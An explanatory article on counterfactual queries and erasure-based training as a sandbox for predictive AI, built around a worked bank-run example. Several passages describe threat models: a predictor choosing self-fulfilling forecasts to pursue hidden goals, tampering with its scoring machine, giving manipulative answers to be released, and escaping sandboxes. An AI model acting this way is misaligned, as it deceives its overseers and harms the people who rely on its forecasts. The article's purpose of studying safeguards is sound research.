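# Counterfactual queries as a sandbox for predictive AI: asking what would happen if the output had no effect

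## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A counterfactual query is a question about what would happen under an assumption that need not be true. In AI safety, the assumption is usually that the answer will have no effect on the world, for example because somebody deletes it unread. Researchers have proposed such queries as a safeguard for AI systems that only make predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the idea into a way of training these systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, adopted it as a virtual sandbox for "Scientist AI", their proposed alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. Both proposals address a problem much older than AI, which is that people act on predictions and their actions can change whether the predictions come true.

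### From an answer to an event

A predictor is an AI system that takes a question, returns a probability or some other forecast, and does nothing else. Older texts call it an oracle. For example, it might give a probability of 0.10 that a certain bank will fail within the year. Checking such probabilities takes many questions, because a single bank either fails or does not. If the predictor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.10 will happen.

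Such a system moves no money and runs no programs. Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and suppose that its designers have sealed it off perfectly, so that nothing leaves it except answers. Those answers can still affect events outside. A depositor reads that the bank is in danger and withdraws her savings, and others do the same. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it cannot pay them all. The predictor's answer is one of the causes of the failure, even though the predictor only answered a question.

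A performative prediction is one that raises or lowers the chance of the event it predicts, because people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service's prediction that a road will be quiet is self-defeating if drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

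The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling kind of prediction, and he also used a bank as his example. Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, opens with a parable in which the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He held that a self-fulfilling prophecy had to begin as a false belief, but later writers use the term more loosely. A forecast can be reasonable when made and still change the probability of what it predicts.

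A prediction can fulfil or defeat itself, depending on how its readers respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides them into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors who join a bank run are trackers, while drivers looking for an empty road are hermits.

### The debate over public predictions

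In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied formally in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the expected winner or to the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a correct public prediction is possible in principle, under fairly mild conditions.

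When a forecaster announces a prediction p, the outcome that follows is R(p), where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The prediction is correct if R(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after people have heard it and reacted. Such a p is called a self-consistent answer, or fixed point. If R is continuous, a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. It must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a fixed point.

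The argument fails without continuity. For example, a government might guarantee all deposits as soon as a published forecast puts a bank's chance of failure at 0.20 or higher. If the guarantee cuts the actual chance from 0.30 to 0.02, any published forecast below 0.20 is too low and any at or above 0.20 is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

Palacio-Vera points out that finding a self-consistent answer, even where one exists, requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that a forecaster may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a less hopeful conclusion than the 1954 results. In a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social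 Events*, reached a more positive result by relaxing the requirements. If the predictor may randomise its forecasts, and those forecasts need only match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests, an efficient procedure can find such a predictor even where the outcome jumps. But Perdomo also constructed a case in which a predictor passes every such test and explains none of the variation in outcomes.

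*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "performative" to machine learning. Machine learning theory usually assumes a fixed source of data that the model does not affect, but the paper lets the data depend on the model in use. In its opening example, a lender judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if, on the data produced by using that model, no other model would do better. Such a model is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent answer. It need not be the most accurate model available, since using another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

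### A bank with three correct forecasts

As an illustration, take an imaginary bank. If nobody publishes a forecast, it fails within the year with probability 0.10. If a newspaper publishes the predictor's forecast p, depositors react and the probability becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

The 0.1 at the front is the bank's risk of failing even if depositors don't react to the forecast. The expression in brackets represents their reaction. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve because depositors barely distinguish one low forecast from another, react sharply in the middle of the range, and have mostly made up their minds near the top. The factor 0.8 limits how much their reaction can add to the risk, so even a forecast of certain failure leaves the bank a 0.10 chance of surviving.

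| Published forecast p | Probability of failure f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.122 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 0.30 | 0.273 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.727 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 1 | 0.900 |

Three of these forecasts come out exactly right. If we measure the forecast from the middle of the range by writing p = 0.5 + u, the formula becomes f(p) = 0.5 + 1.2u − 1.6u³, and the forecast is self-consistent when u = 1.2u − 1.6u³. The only solutions are u = 0 and, from u² = 0.125, u ≈ ±0.354. The self-consistent forecasts are therefore p = 0.5, p ≈ 0.146 and p ≈ 0.854.

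They differ in how they respond to a small error. Suppose the newspaper first publishes 0.10, the predictor works out the resulting probability, the newspaper publishes that instead, and so on. The forecasts run 0.10, 0.122, 0.133, 0.139 and settle at 0.146. Had the first forecast been 0.60, they would have run 0.618, 0.639 and upwards to 0.854. Near either of the outer answers the slope of f is 0.6, so each round shrinks a small error to roughly six tenths of its size. At 0.5 the slope is 1.2 and the error grows. A forecast of 0.49 ends up at 0.146, and a forecast of 0.51 at 0.854. In this sense 0.146 and 0.854 are stable and 0.5 is not. (The "performatively stable" of Perdomo and colleagues is a different notion, which covers all three, because it asks only that an answer be self-consistent.)

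The number of self-consistent answers also depends on the slope. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single published probability judged by squared error, their condition is that the slope is below 1 everywhere. If depositors were calmer, with 0.6 in the formula instead of 0.8, the steepest slope would be 0.9 and the only self-consistent answer would be about 0.126. A self-defeating forecast, where the outcome falls as the forecast rises, can never have more than one self-consistent answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes that several answers will usually qualify. That seems too strong as a general rule, but it fairly describes bank runs and other cases where people strongly follow one another.

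### Why several correct answers are a safety problem

Suppose the bank's regulator asks the predictor for a forecast that will still be correct after publication. Both 0.146 and 0.854 would be correct, but the bank will probably survive if the predictor returns the first and probably fail if it returns the second. The two forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.125, so neither is more accurate. The regulator's question therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

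Checking the predictor's record would not help much, because about 854 of every thousand such banks with a published forecast of 0.854 would fail, and the predictor would look very well calibrated. Merton noticed that human prophets can likewise cite the course of events as proof that they were right all along. To discover that most of those banks would have survived without the forecast, somebody would have to know what happens to similar banks when nobody publishes one.

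A predictor needs no bad intentions for this to happen. Its choice of prediction might depend only on the number from which a search procedure happened to start. Safety researchers worry that there is a choice at all. Bengio and colleagues observe that even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to deliver, and if such a system had somehow acquired goals concerning the real world, it could use this freedom to pursue them without ever stating a falsehood. Training may also reward a predictor for making real outcomes easier to predict, if it is scored on those outcomes. The same predictor might be answering questions about elections or markets as well as banks.

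Heitzig is more concerned about a predictor choosing an outcome than about it influencing one. People consult a predictor because they want its answer to influence them, so influence itself is not a defect. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be self-consistent, because investors and staff will decide how much money and effort to put in based on the prediction. By giving any one of these numbers, the predictor makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make.

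One could set a rule in advance, such as always reporting the lowest self-consistent answer. This works well for the bank but is the worst rule for the startup, where the lowest answer drives the investors away. Somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice favors some outcomes over others, though people can at least read the rule and argue about it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore leave such selections to ordinary, inspectable code outside the predictor, while Heitzig would have the predictor report a set of values instead of a single number.

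A counterfactual query is another way to avoid having to choose. The regulator asks how likely the bank is to fail if nobody reads the answer, and here that question has a single answer, 0.10.

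## Ways to say that the output has no effect

"If nobody reads the answer" is one of several conditions the regulator could put in her question. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues mention two: somebody deletes the output immediately, or somebody takes a mitigating action chosen beforehand. They require only that the question be internally consistent, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

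Any such condition is a no-effect assumption. Its wording matters because each wording describes a different imaginary world, and the bank may be safer in some than in others.

### Where the idea came from

If an AI's operators can blow it up, the AI has a reason to seize the detonator. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) looked for a way to make such an AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it would have no reason to interfere. A predictor could similarly be indifferent to what happens once people read its answers.

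The 2017 design by Armstrong and O'Rourke aims at this. They define an erasure as a random event in which the system hides an answer from everyone and uses it only for scoring. Suppose the question concerns a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The best answer in their design is the expected value of F given erasure. Nobody sees an erased answer, so for every possible answer o,

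E(F | erasure, o) = E(F | erasure).

Changing the answer therefore does not change the quantity it should match, so the bank question has a single correct answer when nobody reads the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke enforced the assumption through the predictor's reward, but Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that a reward is unnecessary. An ordinary sequence predictor can instead receive a special symbol in its input that marks an erasure.

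Other researchers tried to isolate the machine itself. In computing, a sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, reported that every major sandboxing product they examined had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They suggested, among other things, keeping an AI from working out that it is software running in our world, by letting it interact only with a virtual environment that holds few clues about anything outside. A stronger version would place all the AI's computations in a virtual world, with a proof that even a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours, though they doubted that anyone could find such a proof.

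A counterfactual query changes the question but leaves the predictor's knowledge alone, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the result a virtual sandbox. Hiding the outside world instead would not work for a predictor that has to forecast bank failures, since it needs to know about banks, depositors and newspapers. Bengio and colleagues prefer queries that do not refer to the AI at all. Where that is impossible, they suggest stating in the query that the AI is disconnected from its environment.

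### Five versions of the assumption

The main versions differ in how much influence they remove, and those that remove more tend to describe stranger worlds.

| Assumption | What it cuts off | Distance from our world | Can anyone train for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody deletes the answer unread | The content of this answer | Very small, if deletions are routine | Yes, by deleting answers at random |
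| A fixed action follows, whatever the answer | Every response that depends on the answer | Small if people would take the action anyway | Yes, where people can really take the action |
| The predictor does not exist | The answer, and people's knowledge that this predictor is available | Moderate | No known method |
| No such predictors exist | The influence of all predictors of this kind | Large, and larger the more people use them | No known method |
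| A simple default forecast replaces the answer | The predictor's choice of forecast, but not the effect of publishing one | Small, if the default is plausible | In principle, by substituting the default at random |

Deletion changes the least, because it removes only the influence of the answer's content. Asking the question can still have an effect. The regulator still owns a predictor and still asked it about this bank. If depositors learn that she asked and that no forecast appeared, they may conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their savings.

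A fixed action works differently, because people may still read the answer. Suppose the regulator will guarantee all deposits whatever the predictor outputs. She can then ask how likely the bank is to fail given the guarantee. The forecast cannot start a run if the guarantee calms depositors completely, but it still has some influence if some of them react to the number. The answer applies only to a guaranteed bank, so she cannot use it to learn whether the guarantee was necessary. This version suits officials who have already decided what to do and want to know how it will turn out.

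Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, compared several of the other versions. If we ask what would happen in a world where the predictor does not exist, its answers cannot influence anything there. But people in that world would still want forecasts, so they may build or consult another predictor, which brings back the original difficulty.

Supposing that nobody can build any such predictor would close the gap, but it would make the predictions less useful. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, a world without AI systems might still produce good research on making AI safe, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI, because it would have no advanced AI to delay. It is also hard to say what counts as a predictor. Automated trading programs make predictions and have contributed to sudden market crashes, and human investors can inflate a bubble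 without any machines. A question that excludes "predictors" must specify which of these remain.

There is also no obvious way to train for a world without predictors. Developers can delete some answers at random and wait to see what happens, but they cannot randomly move some questions to a world where predictors are impossible. Hudson and Treutlein point out that training on data from before the predictor existed, when it had no influence on events, cannot settle how it will behave later. A predictor that allows for its own influence and one that ignores it will make the same predictions about the past, so both will score equally well.

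The last version in the table is their suggestion for avoiding the gap. The predictor forecasts what would happen if people received a fixed set of default probabilities from a simpler system instead of the predictor's own output. For the bank in the earlier example, a default forecast of 0.10 leads to a failure probability of 0.122, while a default of 0.70 leads to 0.727. Each default gives a unique answer, but the answer depends heavily on the default, so somebody other than the predictor should choose the default.

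*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses another option, which is to ask only about the past. A forecast cannot change whether a bank failed last month. This approach is most reliable when the question concerns the period between the predictor's last training data and its construction, which may be short. The predictor also has one piece of later information, that somebody built it, and its answers may be biased towards histories in which that happens.

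### Learning of a deletion and causing one

Even the simplest version, in which somebody deletes the answer, can be read in two ways. The predictor might treat the deletion as a fact it has learned or as a change imposed from outside, and these readings can give very different probabilities.

Suppose there is a 0.01 chance of a national emergency, such as an attack on the payment system. In an emergency, officials shut down computers and delete the predictor's answer with probability 0.9. At other times, a fault deletes it with probability 0.001. When nobody reads a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.6 in an emergency and 0.095 otherwise.

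Out of 100,000 questions of this kind, about 1,000 fall in emergencies, and officials delete 900 of those answers. The other 99,000 fall in normal times, and faults delete 99 of those answers. So 900 of the 999 deleted answers come from emergencies. The bank fails in about 540 of those 900 cases and in about 9 of the other 99. The failure rate across all 999 cases is therefore 549 out of 999, or about 0.55.

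This calculation uses conditioning, which means treating an assumption as something learned. Learning that somebody deleted the answer is strong evidence of an emergency, and emergencies are bad for banks. An intervention, written do(deletion), sets the variable from outside. It changes beliefs about the effects of the deletion but not about its causes, so the chance of an emergency stays at 0.01. Side by side, the two calculations are:

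P(failure | deletion) = 0.901 × 0.6 + 0.099 × 0.095 ≈ 0.55

P(failure | do(deletion)) = 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.10

The failure rates of 0.6 and 0.095 appear in both lines. Only the weights differ.

Both results are correct, but the regulator wants the second, because she is asking about her own bank without the effect of the forecast. The first applies to a world where something has just wiped her computers, which is not her situation. It could also do harm if a newspaper printed it. By the formula for depositors' reactions in the earlier example, publishing 0.55 raises the probability of failure from 0.10 to about 0.56, so the prediction would nearly fulfil itself, which her question was designed to avoid.

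Random deletion removes the discrepancy between conditioning and intervening. Suppose a device deletes one answer in every hundred at random. Of 100,000 answers it deletes 1,000, about 10 of them in emergencies. About 6 of the 10 banks in emergencies fail, as do about 94 of the other 990, so the failure rate is again 0.10. Whether the device fires is unrelated to whether there is an emergency, so conditioning on its firing gives the same weights as intervening. The two agree whenever the deletion is statistically independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

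However, the question has to mention the device. If officials and faults still delete answers as before, the cases where "somebody or something deleted the answer" include many emergencies, and conditioning on that statement gives about 0.32, whereas conditioning on "the random device deleted the answer" gives 0.10. The erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal are random in the required sense, so their E(F | erasure) is also the answer to the question about an intervention.

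Bengio and colleagues warn that conditional probabilities can become undefined, which suggests that they have conditioning in mind. Their plan could also support interventions, because they want the Scientist AI to express its theories as causal models, in which each variable depends on a few direct causes. Such a model contains the information needed to set one variable without changing its causes.

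### Why an ignored predictor suggests an odd world

Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same effect on a much larger scale. They consider advanced language models that predict what text or images would appear in the world, conditional on text or images that the user provides. In their example, a report that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is already there today.

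People rarely ignore something as useful as a powerful predictor. If the user's text implies that people built one and then ignored its output, the model's prediction will depend on what would explain this. Hubinger and colleagues fear that the most likely explanation might be that a deceptive AI has already taken control. The user wanted a world like ours without the influence of the answer. The model may instead predict what people, or the AI that has replaced them, would write after a catastrophe, and trusting that text would be dangerous.

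They propose a remedy that resembles random erasure. The user describes a world in which people committed in advance to letting a true random number generator decide whether they would read the output, and the generator produced the number for "do not read". If people in the real world have made the same commitment, the description is not especially strange.

The remedy relies on the model treating the number as random. But a user can supply only observations, such as a report that the generator produced a certain number, and somebody might have tampered with the generator or faked the report. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that an intruder controls the generator and would make it produce "do not read". If an honest generator produces "do not read" one time in a hundred, then observing that output raises the probability of an intruder to about 1 percent, but if an honest generator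 does so only one time in a million, the probability rises to 99 percent. A predictor will therefore assign a higher probability to tampering when it conditions on rarer erasures.

Hubinger and colleagues add that people in the predicted world may also notice the coincidence. Seeing an outcome that is very unlikely in reality but guaranteed in a simulation would give them evidence that they live in a simulation, and they might behave differently as a result. Hubinger and colleagues also expect some influence to return through other predictors that people still read. They are generally pessimistic about asking a model to suppose that people ignore its output, and somewhat more hopeful about describing worlds without powerful AI. Describing such a world avoids the unlikely event but makes the predicted world less familiar, which matters more for some questions than for others. The absence of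 AI does little harm to a question about a mathematical proof, but it may make a prediction of next year's share prices much less useful.

### Two worlds in one diagram

Researchers in causality worked out how to calculate with imaginary changes long before anyone applied their methods to AI safety. They represent a situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, and background variables that stand for everything the equations leave out. In the standard example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a road wet and therefore slippery. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) explains that one can predict the effect of switching the sprinkler on by replacing its equation with "on" and leaving the other equations unchanged. The season then no longer affects the sprinkler, so a running sprinkler is no longer evidence about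 the season.

A harder kind of question combines an imaginary change with an observation that contradicts it. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the road was slippery, would the road have been slippery with the sprinkler off? The observation has to inform beliefs about the season and the rain, while the sprinkler is still set to off in the imaginary case. Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network for this purpose in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes a procedure in which one copies the causal model, cuts the arrows leading into the variable to be changed in the copy, and sets that variable to its imaginary value. The two copies share their background variables, so observations from the real world also inform beliefs about the imaginary one. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026)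 still describes twin networks as a prevailing method in ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning about probabilities.

A twin network requires more than the probabilities of failure with and without the forecast, as the bank example shows. Suppose a newspaper published the forecast 0.854, the bank failed, and we want to know whether it would have failed if nobody had read the forecast. Such banks fail with probability 0.854 when depositors read the forecast and 0.10 when they do not, but at least two different answers fit these probabilities exactly. Perhaps one bank in ten is so weak that it fails either way, in which case about 12 percent (0.10/0.854) of the failed banks would have failed anyway. Or perhaps the alarming forecast persuades the owners of every weak bank to put in more money, so that only sound banks fail in the runs, and none of the failed banks would have failed anyway.

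*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) shows in general that the probabilities of what people observe do not determine the answers to such questions, which also depend on the mechanisms behind those probabilities. The probabilities do often put useful bounds on the answers. Here, between 0 and 12 percent of the failures would have happened anyway, so the forecast caused at least 88 percent of them. A regulator who asks before the event needs only the probability under intervention, because she has not yet seen how anyone reacted.

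Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, used a twin network to show what a predictor gains by influencing the world. Their diagrams mark the predictor's decision and reward along with ordinary causes and effects. In the diagram of a predictor whose answers people read, the answer affects the state of the world, which affects the reward. The predictor therefore has the means and an incentive to bring about the events it predicts. In the twin diagram, the answer still affects the real world, but the reward depends on the state of a second world in which nobody reads the answer. No path runs from the answer through the real world to the reward, so this incentive disappears.

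The diagram assumes that somebody can calculate a reward from a world that did not happen. For a practical procedure, Everitt and colleagues refer to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019). In that procedure, either people read the answer or the predictor is rewarded for its accuracy, depending on a coin toss.

### Erasure only in the planning model

A designer can also do without real erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the model that a system learns from the model that it uses to choose its actions. The learned model describes the real world as accurately as possible. A designer then alters it to produce a planning model that deliberately differs from reality. The system finds the action that would score best in the planning model and performs it in the real world.

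In Holtman's version, the predictor's only action is to display text on a screen. In the planning model, the people looking at the screen always find it blank, whatever text the system chooses. The score depends on how well the text predicts what happens to those people. Since the text cannot affect them, the best text is an accurate forecast for a world with a blank screen. The system then displays it to real people, who can read it.

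The blank screen is an intervention that the designer writes directly into the planning model, so the system does not look for an explanation and has no cause to suspect an emergency. It still knows that real people read its answers, because its learned model includes them. Hudson and Treutlein compare this kind of predictor, which aims its answers at an imaginary world, with one that truly believes nobody will read them. They would prefer the second, because it would not know it could influence anything, but they expect it to be much harder to build. A capable system might work out that people read its answers just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

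Holtman's system must forecast what people do when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no examples because the real screen always shows an answer. Holtman suggests using records of occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, a forecast about the wheat harvest gives people no more information about the bank than a blank screen does.

Those occasions may not be typical. If the regulator asks about the bank whenever there is an emergency, the records will contain no emergency in which depositors went without a forecast about the bank. The system would have seen banks fail at a rate of 0.095 in normal times and would have to guess the emergency rate of 0.6. Holtman also suggests adding Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures, some of which would fall in emergencies. If one output in a hundred were erased and one question in a hundred came during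 an emergency, an emergency without a forecast would occur on average once in every 10,000 questions.

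## Training a predictor not to count on being read

Adding "nobody reads the answer" to a question does not guarantee an accurate reply. The predictor must have learned what follows when nobody reads its answers, and its training must not reward it for influencing events. To meet these conditions, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding some answers at random and scoring only those. Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor on a fixed dataset that excludes everything that happens after its release.

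### Scoring only the unread answers

An episode in the design by Armstrong and O'Rourke begins with a question about some measurable quantity F. The predictor gives an answer o, and a random device decides what happens next. Usually there is no erasure. The system then shuts the predictor down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people see the answer. Occasionally the device calls for an erasure, and an automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and sets the reward. The formula for both cases is

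R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If erasures happen with probability ε, the expected reward is then

E(R) = −ε × [Var(F | erasure) + (E(F | erasure) − o)²].

Since o cannot influence F after an erasure, it matters only through the squared term on the right, which is zero when o = E(F | erasure). The best answer is therefore a forecast of F when no one reads the answer. ε does not affect which answer is best, only how often the predictor gets feedback. In the terms of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, the predictor lacks the means to influence events whenever it has an incentive to.

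For the bank in the earlier example, let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected squared error of an erased forecast is 0.09 if the forecast is 0.10 and about 0.66 if it is 0.854. Among published forecasts, 0.854 and 0.146 score equally well.

Scoring published forecasts would also make the choice of scoring rule dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that 2oF − o² works just as well as −(F − o)², since the two differ only by F², which the predictor cannot influence. This holds for erased answers, but for a published, self-consistent forecast the expected value of 2oF − o² is o². A predictor would therefore score 0.73 by answering 0.854 and only 0.02 by answering 0.146, so the rule would in effect reward it for bank failures.

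The automated system can score a forecast only if it can observe the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. Otherwise there is no outcome to compare with the answer, and the predictor learns nothing about treatments of that kind.

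### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The predictor was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took the company's identity as input, output a predicted profit, and learned only from erasures.

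Company 20, for example, makes 6 when nobody sees a forecast, so a fully trained predictor predicts 6, which is exactly right after an erasure. If people read the forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast that stayed correct after publication must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. A network that learned from published forecasts would move towards 10.5, because a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and so on.

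In the experiment, the mean squared error on erased forecasts fell to zero. The error on published forecasts did not, because the network was still predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts. Under the profit rule, if the network predicts that profit correctly and the forecast is published, the company makes 1.3 times that amount. The forecast is therefore 7.5 too low for company 1 and exactly right for company 26. The mean squared error, with all 26 companies weighted equally, is about 19.

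These results confirm the arithmetic, but they are weak evidence of safety. Each company has only one self-consistent forecast, so the network never had to select among several. Its only input was the company's identity, so it could hardly have inferred that it had readers.

### Erasure as ordinary machine learning

Armstrong's 2019 version is for systems that predict the next item in a sequence. It needs no reward, only a symbol e that marks when a prediction was erased unread. The predictor is given a history h of observations and its own earlier predictions, and must always give the best prediction for h followed by e, even when people will read it. As in the original design, a hidden prediction cannot affect what it predicts unless information about it leaks out. The operators would need to keep e out of the permanent history whenever they read the prediction. Otherwise the predictor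 would learn from mislabelled cases, and e would gradually stop meaning that nobody had read the prediction.

Armstrong also suggests running the predictor with and without the symbol to see how much its predictions could influence events. For the bank, it would answer 0.10 with the symbol and perhaps 0.146 or 0.854 without it. A large gap is a clear warning, but a small one is less informative because the predictor may have returned the milder of two self-consistent forecasts.

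Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the whole design is a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with correct answers. An erasure means that the current question has become a training example. The predictor must keep learning while people use it, and its output must stay in protected storage until scoring so that it cannot affect the label. Until then, other people may see the question but not the output.

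Dai took the random selection from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which recommends choosing which cases to label only after the system has responded to them. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave well only on the training cases. Christiano describes this as a formal guarantee that training and use will not noticeably differ. The guarantee covers the answers but not their effects. An answer that does no harm in protected storage may still start a bank run when a newspaper prints it. Rare faults also take a long time to show up in training. If one answer in 10,000 is badly wrong and the device erases one answer in a hundred, a badly wrong answer will become a training example about once in a million questions.

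In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that a capable predictor might tamper with that machine. Dai at first thought the risk would be much smaller if the machine only measured the distance between an answer and a label, but then pointed out that training cannot distinguish a predictor that aims for a small error from one that aims for a small *recorded* error, because the two behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper.

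### What erasure costs

If the device erases 1 percent of answers, 100 questions yield one label on average, with a 37 percent chance of none. A label for a question about next year's bank failures also takes a year to arrive. Users lose the erased answer, possibly in an emergency. They cannot simply ask again, because a second answer could restore the influence that the erasure removed.

Erasing 10 percent of answers would produce ten times as many labels as erasing 1 percent, but would also lose ten times as many answers. Armstrong said in a discussion under *Oracle paper*, his online announcement of the design, that he would rather erase answers less often than let people repeat their questions. Erasing less often would leave users with fewer gaps but slow learning, so it suits a predictor that has already learned a great deal from other sources.

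Hudson and Treutlein call this kind of training expensive and time-consuming, and say it gives up some chances to learn. The developers can see what happened after the other 99 questions, but they cannot use those outcomes for scoring without rewarding influence. Christiano is less troubled by the small number of labels because he has in mind tasks that people label by hand, where labeling more than a small fraction of cases would be impractical anyway. In forecasting, events supply the labels without human labeling, but a developer who relies on erasure has to ignore most of them.

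### Keeping each episode separate

The reward formula covers a single episode, so a predictor that optimized for reward in later episodes could get around it. One commenter on Armstrong's announcement imagined a predictor that gives the same manipulative answer to every question. Eventually someone would read the answer and release the predictor, which could then give itself the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward, so they can define it and train the predictor one episode at a time. They need the predictor to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for its score on the present question.

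Whether training produces myopia depends on the learning algorithm. In the comments on Dai's post, a user called Ofer described an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters after each failed episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. This algorithm favours models that make their own future episodes easier, because they last longer, even though it evaluates only one episode at a time. Evan Hubinger said that population-based training, in which developers train several models side by side and keep the more successful ones, can have a similar effect.

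Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error on the current example. Dai expected this to gradually remove any concern for later episodes, since acting on that concern would make the current prediction less accurate. Hubinger was less confident, because models that look further ahead might be simpler and therefore easier for training to find. The discussion ended without agreement on this point.

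### Training without feedback from use

The Scientist AI proposal does not score the predictor on its answers to users. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe training as a computation on a static dataset with a fixed objective, which changes only the predictor's parameters. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, observes the results and adjusts itself to get more reward, so it can improve its score by changing the world.

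The predictor's target is a posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution, the prior, once the data are taken into account. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the target for the probability of y given x is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. Nothing in this formula refers to events after training. Developers can train the predictor without releasing a single answer, and users never lose one to an erasure.

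Feedback can still enter when developers choose which version to release. Suppose they test two versions of a predictor by publishing forecasts for many banks like the one in the example. Version A gives each bank a 0.10 chance of failure, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast. Version B says that every bank will certainly fail. Under the formula for depositors' reactions, about 12 percent of version A's banks fail, and its mean squared error is 0.108. Version B's forecasts raise the failure rate to 90 percent, and its error is only 0.100. Developers who keep the version with the smaller error will therefore keep B. If they had tested both versions on records of banks without published forecasts, they would have kept A, whose error would have been 0.09 against 0.90 for B.

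The 2026 paper excludes this kind of choice by requiring consequence invariance, which means that no training signal depends on how the predictor's answers affect the world. The training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor) must not favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers.

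In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, which is developing the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that this forbids developers to use reinforcement learning based on the effects of answers or to train the predictor to improve its expected future performance. Developers may still compare checkpoints on the original dataset. If they later observe what happened after an answer, they may add that as an ordinary observation to a larger dataset for a new training run. The predictor may also learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as training does not reward it for bringing any of them about.

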